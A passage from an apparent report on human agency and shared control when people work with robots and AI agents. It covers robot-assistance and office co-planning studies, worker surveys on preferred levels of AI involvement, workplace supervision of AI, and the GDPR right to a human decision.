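But extra assistance doesn't always reduce the feeling of control. In *SUBTA* (2026), 12 people assembled objects with a two-armed robot that already helped with movements such as placing parts. When the researchers added visual guidance about what to do next, ratings of control and ease of override rose slightly, from about 5.4 to 5.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing operators where to go may reduce their agency less than moving their hands for them.

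### When somebody else programs the robot

Who programs or controls a robot may affect its user's sense of agency more than how autonomous the robot is. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots, each described in words and pictures, and to rate from 1 to 5 how much agency they would feel. The researchers then estimated how two features affected the ratings: whether the robot acted autonomously, and whether a third party (its manufacturer or a remote operator) programmed or controlled it.

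Their model starts at 3.37 for a robot that the user steers. It subtracts 0.87 if the robot is autonomous and 2.00 if a third party is involved, and adds back 0.98 if both are true:

| Robot | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.37 | 3.4 |
| Autonomous, and the user taught it | 3.37 − 0.87 | 2.5 |
| A remote professional steers it | 3.37 − 2.00 | 1.4 |
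| Autonomous, and the manufacturer programmed it | 3.37 − 0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 | 1.5 |

When a third party was in charge, the robot's autonomy made almost no difference to how participants rated their agency. Participants who trusted the third party, however, rated their agency 1.25 points higher, which would raise the rating for the remote professional's robot to about the same level as for the robot the user had taught.

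The comparison between the two autonomous robots isn't entirely fair. The robot that learned from the user was described as having a controller the user could take over with. The manufacturer's robot was described without one, and as a robot that might start some tasks without a command. Participants may have been responding to the override as well as to who did the programming. None of the 21 participants, all aged 18 to 34, used a robot in the study, and some disliked the remote professional because a stranger would see their post.

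Preferences also depended on the task. Most participants wanted the robot to work autonomously when watering plants or fetching the mail, but they overwhelmingly wanted to steer it themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine.

Neither study involved an employer, but together they suggest what could happen when an employer sets α. If the warehouse set it to 0.75 on every robot arm, operators would lose some of the feeling of control because the software would dominate the movement. They might lose more because they had no part in choosing the setting or teaching the robot. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants said that buying a robot would itself make them feel responsible for what it did, but employees whose employer installed the robot would lack that reason to feel responsible.

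The employer could let operators demonstrate the task to the robot or choose α themselves within safe limits. Trust might also lessen the loss, as it did in the survey. But a worker who trusts the company's engineers and feels in control at α = 0.75 still cannot steer the arm away from the wrong box.

### Small studies, and few workers in them

Abbink and colleagues believe that shared control can reduce the problems of traded control, such as lost skill and awareness, but they concede that solid evidence is lacking. They attribute this to researchers, including themselves, usually testing shared control against manual control and on the tasks they built the system for. In 2022, de Winter and colleagues still found only a few experiments that directly compared shared and traded control.

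The experiments are also small. In Hagenow and colleagues' review, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, which usually means that the researchers only demonstrated the system. The median among the rest was 10. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, so researchers can learn little from them about what happens to a worker's skill or habits over years. Hagenow and colleagues suggest, for instance, that someone whose robot makes good coffee and terrible tea might gradually stop having tea. The robot's abilities would have shaped this person's choice even though nobody overruled them.

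Only nine of the papers dealt with industrial robots. Small studies often recruited experts such as surgeons, but others relied on substitutes. *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) tested virtual fixtures for cutting tissue models. Eight of its ten participants were medical students who had never operated a robot remotely, and the other two worked in the laboratory. Participants generally did better with the fixtures, but no difference was statistically significant. *Touching the tumor boundary* (2025), a pilot study of breast surgery, found that fixtures might help surgeons avoid leaving cancer behind and reduce their mental load. It also found that surgeons would need thorough training and the fixtures could disrupt the way they work.

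Students are a poor substitute in tests for the people who would do the job. Abbink and colleagues note that surgeons tend to reject systems they think will hinder them, and that tests with surgeons can give different results from tests with other people. The same probably applies to other skilled operators. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) reports that excavator drivers take five to ten years to become experts, and argues that future machines should draw on that expertise while giving novices more support. A stiff guiding force that helps a beginner dig a straight trench could be a nuisance to an expert.

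The software is changing faster than researchers can test it with workers. Only three papers in Hagenow and colleagues' review used large language models, all from 2024. Newer systems let a person redirect a robot by speaking to it, sketching a path or nudging its arm. *SAPS* (2026) blends joystick commands with those of a model trained in advance on many tasks. Its main experiment had 14 participants, recruited with flyers.

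## Office work planned and done jointly with AI agents

A worker and an AI agent writing a report together can share a document, a web browser or a plan, but they can't feel each other's movements as they could through a shared steering wheel or robot arm. Researchers have built several systems for sharing work in this way and tested them on jobs such as planning trips, analysing data and designing web pages. The systems differ in whether the person and the agent can act at the same time, and in how much the person's input changes the result.

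### Ways to work on the same task

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that combines several ways for people and agents to work together. In its example of co-planning, an employee needs to book a shuttle to work. The agent first proposes a plan as a short list of steps in plain English. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point by editing the list or typing a comment, and nothing further happens until they accept the plan.

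Once the agent starts work, the employee can watch it use a web browser and take over to choose a different seat. The agent can also hand a step to the employee, such as entering payment details, and it asks for approval before consequential actions. The developers sorted the types of action in advance, so the agent can always scroll down a page without asking but must always ask before it uploads a file. Clicking a button might be harmless or might complete a purchase, so a separate AI model decides whether each click needs approval.

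Magentic-UI's agent stops when the employee takes over the browser. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, the person and the agent have the same document open, and either can change it or send a message at any time. The person can see changes on the screen, but the agent needs a signal, so the software notifies it when the document changes, a message arrives or nothing has happened for a while. In the most developed version, the agent then decides whether to act, write to the person or wait.

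### What happened when nobody had to wait

Shao and colleagues tested agents built on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. The agents planned trips, analysed data tables and wrote the "related work" sections of research papers, which cover earlier studies.

In the first tests, another language model played the person and had extra information about what that person wanted. Working together improved the results of finished tasks but left more tasks unfinished when the 30-step limit ran out. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, counts unfinished trip plans as zero.

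| Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plans finished | Score of finished plans (0 to 1) | Score of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| With a simulated person | 68% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| The same, with a separate step for deciding whether to act, write or wait | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

So collaboration made this agent worse overall until it got better at deciding when to act and when to talk.

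Shao and colleagues recruited 99 people for 150 sessions with a GPT-4o agent. People made sure every session produced a result. They preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone for 86% of trip plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related work sections. However, they were judging work they had helped to produce, and the agent working alone had only the original request. Part of the advantage may come from people having told their own agent what they wanted.

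Between 21% and 32% of people's actions were direct changes to the shared work, such as text edits. The share was highest for related work sections, where people often had firm views on how to organise the papers. People were also least satisfied with these sessions (3.1 out of 5), because they often had to instruct the agent step by step.

To test whether removing turns helped, the researchers built a second version that locked the person's controls while the agent was acting. Professional travel planners and data analysts tried both versions with the same agent. In each of the two tasks, 14 out of 20 preferred the version without turns. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for travel and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis. People evidently liked not having to wait, but the scores for the work itself rose by only 0.02 to 0.03.

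### Designers and an agent on one canvas

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system for designers that comes closest to shared control. Its agent works inside Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps, and makes one visible change at a time, so a designer can see it draw a button and guess what will come next.

The first version of the system could not distinguish a designer's changes from its own. It sometimes misread or reversed the designer's edits, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening. They were still allowed to edit the page, but had little reason to if their edits might not last.

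The second version, CLEO, records who changed what and gives priority to the designer. It revises its plan only if the designer's changes conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve professional designers used it for 255 turns, each consisting of a request and the agent's work on it. They could do several things during one turn:

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
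|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69% |
| Worked alongside it | 34% |
| Gave it new instructions | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

Designers often worked alongside CLEO because some changes, such as the spacing between two elements, are easier to make than to describe. One designer in the earlier study had wanted to "just jump in and show it". Designers also sometimes got new ideas from a half-finished page after making the request.

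The 34% figure overstates how often designers shared control with CLEO, because it includes turns in which a designer copied part of CLEO's unfinished work and developed it separately. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether working this way produced better designs.

### Is this shared control?

Magentic-UI does not meet Abbink and colleagues' definition of shared control, even if the definition's physical requirement is dropped, because the person and the agent never control the browser at the same time. It combines traded control, with frequent handovers, and human-in-the-loop approval for risky actions.

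Collaborative Gym comes closer to joint work because the person and the agent can act at the same time. But when the person edits the introduction while the agent searches for papers, they are dividing the work, and they influence each other mostly through messages. CLEO comes closest when the designer and agent adjust the same element, but the agent takes the designer's changes into account only between its own steps, so the two are still taking turns at the level of individual steps.

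Speed is a bigger obstacle to shared control. Suppose an insurer's model writes 50 words a second and the claims handler reads four. The model can rewrite a 300-word letter in six seconds, but the handler needs 75 seconds to read it, so the handler can only review the finished draft. This breaks Abbink and colleagues' rule that the person must have time to influence the robot. CLEO gives designers that time partly by working in small, visible steps. A much faster agent might be harder to share control with.

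One reply is that people can share control of the plan instead of the text. Abbink and colleagues apply shared control to plans and decisions, and a six-step plan changes slowly enough for a person to follow. CLEO's designers sometimes completed a later step while the agent worked on an earlier one. If the agent then adjusts the rest of its plan, both are shaping the plan as they work.

This reply holds only if the plan stays open to changes during the work. If the person edits a plan, accepts it and then waits for the result, the person and the agent are still taking turns, but over a plan instead of a draft. The plan must also determine what the agent does. Several people who tried Magentic-UI changed the plan partway through and found that the agent did not follow the change. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

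### When people edit the plan

Even when an agent follows the plan, people may not improve it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an agent on six simulated everyday jobs, such as setting an alarm and booking a television repair. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could check and correct each action as it happened, and others could do both or neither. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is very old by current standards.

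The table shows how often the agent completed the job correctly:

| Job | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six jobs | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never carried out the second. Participants who could edit the plan only had to split that step, but roughly nine in ten still ended up with the wrong result. The trip plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who checked each action had a chance to correct that choice.

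Editing also made good plans worse. The three plans that started with a perfect quality score of 5 fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 on average when participants could change them. The researchers conclude that involvement in execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. The comparison is fair, but involvement in execution clearly helped with only one job, the trip.

Participants also had trouble recognising a bad plan. Among those who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome, and 81% to 97% trusted each good one. The flawed plans looked much like the good ones because they were well organised and covered most of what the request asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Being able to edit made the work more mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence in the plan, without making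 their trust more accurate. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, and this experiment gives reason to doubt that every revision improves the plan.

However, the experiment may understate what people can contribute. The participants were working on somebody else's alarm and holiday, so they knew only what was in the written request. In a 12-person trial of Magentic-UI, by contrast, participants often edited plans to add their own preferences and valued being able to do so.

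### Which edits help

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of changing a plan. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, shows the plan as a diagram of linked steps, each assigned to an agent that specialises in a task such as mathematics or web search. Thirteen people at an industry research laboratory repaired faulty plans using two versions of the prototype. The basic version let them comment on the whole plan or edit individual steps by hand. The advanced version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan, or have the AI merge steps or split one.

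Participants got the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks with the basic tools and in 33 of 52 with the advanced ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the advanced tools did not produce the expected improvement. They made structural editing feel less demanding (3.9 instead of 4.4 on a seven-point scale), while the number of operations per task rose from about 30 to 45.

Among the advanced tools, AI-assisted merging and splitting went with better plans than comments on a selected part. Selecting the right part is difficult, because a step elsewhere may depend on it. In a separate test without people, a model received 250 damaged plans for solving maths problems, along with comments on how to repair them. It could either rewrite the whole plan or only the part that needed changing:

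| How the model revised the plan | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84% |
| Rewrote the selected part while seeing the whole plan | 66% |
| Rewrote the selected part without seeing the rest | 55% |

The most accurate method also gives the person the least control over what changes. Participants saw it as risky and compared it to rolling dice. They mixed methods, often commenting to make a large change and then fixing the details by hand. Early in a session they checked intermediate results, but as they got tired they accepted answers that merely looked plausible, much as programmers do after many permission prompts.

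The largest published gain from a person's help comes from Magentic-UI, but the person was simulated. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question. The simulated user commented on the plan, gave help when the agent asked for it (in 10% of tasks), and supplied the final answer when the agent had none (in 18% of tasks). Those final answers alone could account for most of the 21.6-point gain, so the results don't show how much came from better plans.

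### How much an agent should do unasked

An agent that shares a workspace must also decide which actions to take without asking. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested this with 50 people in a video game set in an office. The player and a robot sort books, file documents and answer the door for deliveries. Only the player can pick up documents, and only the robot can fetch their labels.

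Four groups each had a robot with a fixed level of autonomy. At the lowest level, the robot only followed commands; at the second, it asked what to do; at the third, it suggested actions; and at the highest, it acted and told the player afterwards. A fifth group had a robot that changed its level to suit the situation. For example, it fetched a label if it was confident about the colour and asked if it was not. In every group, the player's commands took priority.

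Teams with the adaptive robot scored highest, averaging 220 points, while the other averages ranged from 197 to 211. According to the study's abstract, performance was best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant, and each group had only ten people. The evidence is firmer that the adaptive robot and the most autonomous one helped teams accept more deliveries. Players gave the adaptive robot about 18 commands per round, compared with 30 for the robot that never acted on its own.

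Players disliked advice about their own work. The most autonomous robot made 140 suggestions that they do something differently, and they responded to only 22. One player was annoyed to be asked to answer the door when already on the way there. Players wanted the robot to take more initiative with its own tasks and leave theirs alone. Office workers may well feel the same about an agent that fixes the footnotes and then proposes a new order for their argument.

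### Time and interruptions

Questions can add up quickly. The robot that kept asking what to do sent 2,181 messages in 30 eight-minute rounds, about nine a minute, and players responded to 27% of them.

Successful collaborations can take very different amounts of effort. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) reanalysed the Collaborative Gym sessions with real people and added 42 sessions in which people used GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, to analyse data and make a chart. It measured effort in tokens (words or pieces of words), counting everything the person typed and half of what the AI wrote, since reading is faster than writing. Among trip plans with the same top rating, effort ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference.

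Longer conversations were associated with better related work sections but worse charts. The length of the conversation may not have caused either difference, because people may also talk more when the work is going badly. In the more productive sessions, the AI tended to ask its questions early and people spent less effort on corrections. This supports a modest form of co-planning, in which the agent clears up ambiguities before it starts.

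The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI had mixed feelings about interruptions. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and three disliked having to approve a plan change they had just requested. But several wanted more questions about their preferences, and two of them wanted the questions all at once. Eight complained about delays. Shared control requires attention, but many wanted to leave the agent in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

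### Whether a person's help still matters as agents improve

People help an agent partly by doing what it cannot do, and this benefit shrinks as agents improve. Magentic-UI scored 51.9% on the GAIA benchmark with a well-informed helper, but by July 2025 the best autonomous system on the public leaderboard had scored 80% on a different set of GAIA questions. By then, using a stronger model worked better than adding a helper to a weak one. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of generative AI is consistent with this, since people working with AI still did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

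People also help by supplying information the agent lacks. In the Magentic-UI trial, an agent looking up aquarium prices assumed that a participant did not live in Washington State. A more capable model might ask where the participant lived, but it could not work that out by itself. This benefit should therefore remain as models improve, though it may not require shared control, because workers can often include such information in the first request or give it when asked.

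Some of CLEO's designers discovered what they wanted only by watching the page take shape, so they could not have put those preferences into a plan beforehand. For work like this, being able to step in partway through should remain useful even if the agent makes no mistakes. However, the evidence is thin, and CLEO's first version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

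Some researchers have started to reverse the usual roles, so that the agent directs the work and the person assists. In *Human Tool* (2026), the agent controls the whole task and calls on the person when needed, as it would call on a piece of software. When the task is a story, the agent manages the structure and asks the person for ideas, criticism and judgements of taste. *CoWriter* (2026) describes an agent that leads the entire writing process while drawing out the user's input, and notes that expert and creative writers may prefer less guidance. People can still influence the result in these systems, perhaps a great deal, but they may have no say over when the agent asks for their input.

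## What workers want, and who chooses the arrangement

In the earlier cases, an employer, a vendor or a research team usually chose how workers would divide their work with a machine. Several surveys have asked people what they would prefer, but the answers are easy to misread, and employers don't necessarily act on them.

### Five levels of human involvement

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels. The right-hand column applies each level to the insurer's letter about the flooded kitchen:

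| Level | Definition | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles the task entirely by itself | The model writes and sends it |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best work | The handler answers an occasional question |
| H3 | Person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | They work out the letter between them |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully | The model cannot finish until the handler rules on the cabinets |
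| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | The handler guides every sentence |

Shao and colleagues don't regard a higher level as better. They suggest automating tasks at H1 and H2, and building collaborative tools for tasks at the other levels.

The tasks came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. The researchers kept tasks that people do on a computer at least monthly, such as a credit analyst judging how risky a loan is. Workers talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared being replaced, rated how much they would want an AI system to do it completely, and then chose a level on the scale. Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated what AI could already do on the same 844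 tasks, with at least two rating each task.

Equal partnership (H3) was workers' most common choice in more occupations than any other level. Workers and experts agreed on the level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower one for the remaining quarter. The experts put 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, mostly at H1. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5.

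### What the 45.2% counts

The survey's most quoted figure, 45.2% for an equal partnership with AI (H3), is a share of occupations. In the paper, H3 was the dominant level in 47 of the 104 occupations. *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents the figure as the share of respondents who prefer an equal partnership.

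The share of occupations counted as preferring equal partnership (H3) can be very different from the share of workers who chose it. Suppose ten credit analysts rate a task, four choose H3, and two each choose H1, H2 and H4. The task counts as H3 although six of the ten analysts chose something else. If most of the occupation's tasks count as H3, the occupation counts as preferring equal partnership. The published figures therefore don't show what share of workers chose H3.

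The summary also reports that 35.6% of respondents wanted human oversight at critical points. That figure is probably also a share of occupations, since 37 out of 104 is 35.6%. The summary contains a similar mistake about workers' worries, reporting that 45% of workers doubted AI's accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that 28% of participants expressed some fear or negative feeling about using AI, and that 45% of this group, or about 13% of all participants, mentioned a lack of trust.

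### Needing a person and wanting to be one

A bigger problem is that workers rated "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to do the task effectively, not how much they wanted. Someone who hates compiling sales reports would choose a high level if they thought AI gets them wrong, while someone who loves the work might choose H1 if they thought AI could do it alone.

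So the gap between workers and experts may be partly a disagreement about what AI can do. Workers may know things about a task that don't appear in its one-line description, such as which client always disputes the figures. They may also underestimate AI agents they have never used. The experts only partly agreed with each other, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their ratings are also out of date. They put mathematicians at H5, which few experts would do now.

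The other question, about how much workers would want AI to do the task completely, is a better guide to what they want. Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of tasks, with average ratings above the midpoint. When workers were at least moderately in favour, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69.4% of those ratings). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks were above the midpoint. One worker in that sector wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "No content creation".

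However, people who do the same task differ widely around these averages. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in the desire for automation. Most of the rest was differences between people rating the same task, or noise. A manager who gave everyone the arrangement that matched a task's average would disappoint many of them.

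### One line or four

The Human Agency Scale also puts every arrangement on a single line, from a machine that works alone to one that always needs a person, so it can't distinguish being needed from being in charge. Cigna's denials, for example, would rate about H4 because each needed a doctor's signature, but the doctors had very little influence.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) proposes four separate dimensions. The insurer could write its letter in two ways. In the first, the model writes the whole letter on the handler's instructions and the handler approves it. In the second, the model repeatedly prompts the handler for facts and phrases, then sends the letter once it meets the model's criteria.

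| Dimension | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: how much of the work the AI does | All of the writing | About half |
| Collaboration: how involved the person stays | Only at the start and end | Throughout |
| Leadership: who directs the work | The handler | The model |
| Authority: who has the final say | The handler | The model |

The second arrangement involves the handler more but gives them less control. On a single scale, it would look more human than the first.

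To see whether people make these distinctions, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each participant considered nine imaginary situations, each from a different area of life, such as travel, personal finance or work. They rated how much of the task they wanted AI to do, how much collaboration the task would need, and how far AI should take the lead.

People who saw a need for more collaboration did not want AI to do less, as would be expected if all of these fell on a single scale. After the researchers adjusted for trust, leadership and other factors, a one-point rise in collaboration went with a change of only 0.01 points in the amount of work people wanted AI to do, a fairly precise estimate (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.05). People who wanted AI to lead, however, also tended to want it to do more.

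The collaboration question has the same weakness as Stanford's, because it was about what the task needed. People's own descriptions of what they wanted give some further evidence. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included help or collaboration, 48.0% included AI doing the task itself, and 25.6% included both. If the two wishes were unrelated, about 31.8% of answers would have included both. So people who wanted one were slightly less likely to want the other, but many wanted both.

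The evidence for authority as a fourth dimension is weaker because the survey had no question about it. The idea came from the written answers. One person, for example, wanted AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of answers included an explicit request to keep this kind of control. More people might have asked for it if the researchers had raised it, but the survey can't show how many. The survey also dealt mostly with life outside work, and none of the participants had to use the arrangement they described.

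### What developers would build

Workers rarely build the tools they use, so their preferences matter only if somebody else acts on them. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey. They found that 41.0% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate, and called this a critical mismatch. But about 44% of all the tasks in the survey were of this kind, so the start-ups chose tasks roughly as they would have if workers' wishes made no difference.

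In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers how an AI system should behave when it helps with their tasks, and 197 developers how they would design one. The survey covered 171 tasks. The researchers then used GPT-4o to imitate both groups and produce ratings for about 10,000 more tasks.

Workers and developers differed most on whether systems should be straightforward, as workers wanted, or polite, as developers preferred. The gap averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale in the sectors where the groups clearly differed. Workers also preferred tolerant systems, while developers preferred strict ones. This has more to do with agency, because a strict system makes it harder for workers to use professional judgement when information doesn't fit the standard fields. The difference was largest in community and social services, where staff often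 have to deal with such information. Both groups wanted systems that people could challenge.

The researchers also found that workers tended to feel freer to decide how to do tasks that were more exposed to AI, meaning that AI patents describe similar work. The difference was small, and a measure based on patents doesn't show that employers are automating these tasks. Exposed tasks also appeared to be more creative, but that result disappeared when the researchers used only the ratings from real people, while the main disagreements between workers and developers remained. The developers were answering a survey, and many worked in general software or IT. People who design workplace AI for a living may have other priorities, including what employers will pay for.

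### Jobs that turned into supervision

Another work called *Humans in the Loop*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report by Armstrong and Shah (2026), covers what employers have done so far. Their group studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, manufacturing and finance between 2023 and 2025. In one application after another, professionals moved from doing a task to supervising it. Doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, and lawyers checked clauses that AI had picked out of long documents.

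Some jobs supervising AI are tedious because they consist of reading through the AI's output. Others involve interpreting information and working out what has gone wrong, which takes more skill and is more interesting. Armstrong and Shah point out that older supervisory jobs vary in the same way. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have demanding, well-paid work, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those factory jobs.

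What the job was like before also matters. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, AI turns recordings of patients' visits into medical notes, which the doctor reviews. The hospitals had tried sending the recordings to an office abroad, where staff wrote the notes for the doctor to check. AI took over the overseas staff's work, while the doctor remained a reviewer.

The arrangement came about in three main ways. Some companies gave employees a general AI tool and let them find uses for it. One large insurer, which the report calls Lambda, built such a tool in about a month and gave staff a ten-minute tutorial. Management chose other uses. At Lambda, a committee reviewed proposals for AI applications, and about thirty of more than 300 went live in 2023. Other AI features appeared in software that companies already had, so neither the employer nor the worker decided to adopt them. This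 last route may be the worst for workers' sense of agency if office software is like household robots, which people felt less control over when a third party had programmed them.

In *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, a summary from MIT's business school, Murray emphasises workers' freedom to use these tools how and when they want and to decline when they don't trust the results. This freedom gives workers real agency and suits the wide differences in what they want, but it applies mainly to the general tools. A handler who can choose whether to ask a chatbot for advice may still have to work through a queue of drafts. The people the researchers interviewed were often managers, who may see more freedom in an arrangement than their staff do.

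A worker's free choice also affects other people. One financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less as they used more AI. Asking the AI instead of a colleague saves both employees time, but a junior employee may miss a conversation that would have taught them how the business works.

### Assistant, arbiter or manager

Interviews with workers give a less comfortable picture. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, spoke to 16 people at their workplaces about AI systems they used regularly, and found that the systems had three roles:

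| AI's role | Example | Who decides | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flagging possible findings on a scan | The doctor | Warnings about when the system is unreliable |
| Arbiter | Approving or refusing a loan | The system | Reasons to give the customer, and a way to report exceptions |
| Manager | Assigning shifts or recommending job candidates | Formally a person, but following the system is the default | A view of the system's patterns over time, and a way to challenge them |

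Explanations of the AI's output therefore serve different purposes in different jobs. A radiologist can use one to check the AI's reasoning against their own, while a loan officer needs one that makes sense to somebody else. A banker told the researchers, "[E]ven though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Other bankers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought the system had overlooked what mattered in these cases, but they had little means of giving it that feedback.

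Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: the worker still answers for a decision that the AI now makes. It resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the worker takes the blame in ordinary conversations with customers, not only after an accident. More human involvement, as the Stanford scale defines it, would not necessarily help, because the bankers were already heavily involved in explaining decisions rather than making them.

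Managers in a human-in-the-loop design can lose practical control over decisions without any change to the rules. A recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation but said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Supervisors in Allegheny County had the same problem with mandatory screen-ins. Workers with less formal authority sometimes ignored the system. One crew member at a chain said staff followed the system's schedule for a while after an inspection, then went back to doing what they liked. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

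These 16 interviews can't show how common each role is. All the assistants were in healthcare, all the arbiters in finance and all the managers in management, so some of the differences between roles may come from the industries. But the interviews suggest questions to settle before an employer installs a system: where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output, and what that person will need. Lee and colleagues add that somebody must have the authority to settle them. That is usually the employer, unless the law gives workers a right to be consulted.

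### Three ways of using the same tool

When people can choose for themselves, they choose very differently. In *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues examined how 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem. They all had the same tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the same task. The researchers looked at who decided what needed doing and who worked out how to do it, and found three styles:

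| Style | Share | How they worked | Effect on skill, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with the AI throughout the task | Learned new skills in working with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Stayed in charge of the problem and used AI for selected parts | Deepened their business expertise |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over the whole problem and accepted the answer with little change | Developed neither |

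(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The effects on skill are plausible and fit the pattern Shen and Tamkin saw among programmers. But the consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may already have been more interested in the problem. A single task also can't show how a person's expertise changes over several years.

The self-automators suggest that workers may not keep their agency just because employers let them choose how to work. Nobody made these consultants hand over to AI both what to do and how to do it. They had the authority to change the answer and chose their own way of working, but they had little influence on the result and got little practice. Cigna's doctors did much the same, but under pressure from their employer.

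People have good reasons to hand over work they find dull, so it would be patronising to treat every such choice as a mistake. In most of the favourable ratings in the Stanford survey, workers mentioned having better things to do. A consultant who automates a routine case to spend the afternoon with a client has arguably gained agency over the working day. An employer that banned this, or forced everyone to work like a centaur, would take away workers' choice of how to work, even if the aim was to protect their ability to make decisions.

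The choice is easier to defend if the consultant can still do the work and knows what they are giving up. But the choice also affects people who had no part in it. A client may wrongly think the consultant has considered the problem, and Armstrong and Shah warn that colleagues are unlikely to trace an error back to the person who let it through. If the consultant's manager then sets deadlines that only self-automators can meet, the next consultant won't have the same choice.

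## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Most laws on human oversight would not stop a manager from setting such deadlines. Legislators wrote them mainly to protect the people a decision affects, such as borrowers, patients and drivers, with the worker who makes the decision as a safeguard. Some require little more than a signature. Others require that the worker be given training, information or protection from punishment, which can change what the worker is able to do.

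### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Processing is automated if it happens without human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

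A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the regulation's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, a company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company can therefore involve a person before the decision or, in these cases, make one available afterwards. Suppose the insurer's model rejects the claim for the kitchen cabinets and the letter is sent automatically. If the insurer relies on its contract with the policyholder, the policyholder can ask for a person to review the claim. Few may ask, though, just as Cigna expected few patients to appeal.

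If a handler approves each letter, the insurer can argue that the decision isn't "solely" automated and so Article 22 doesn't apply. In guidance from 2018, European regulators wrote that a token gesture is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But neither the article nor the guidance guarantees the handler a minimum time per letter.

### When a score settles the matter

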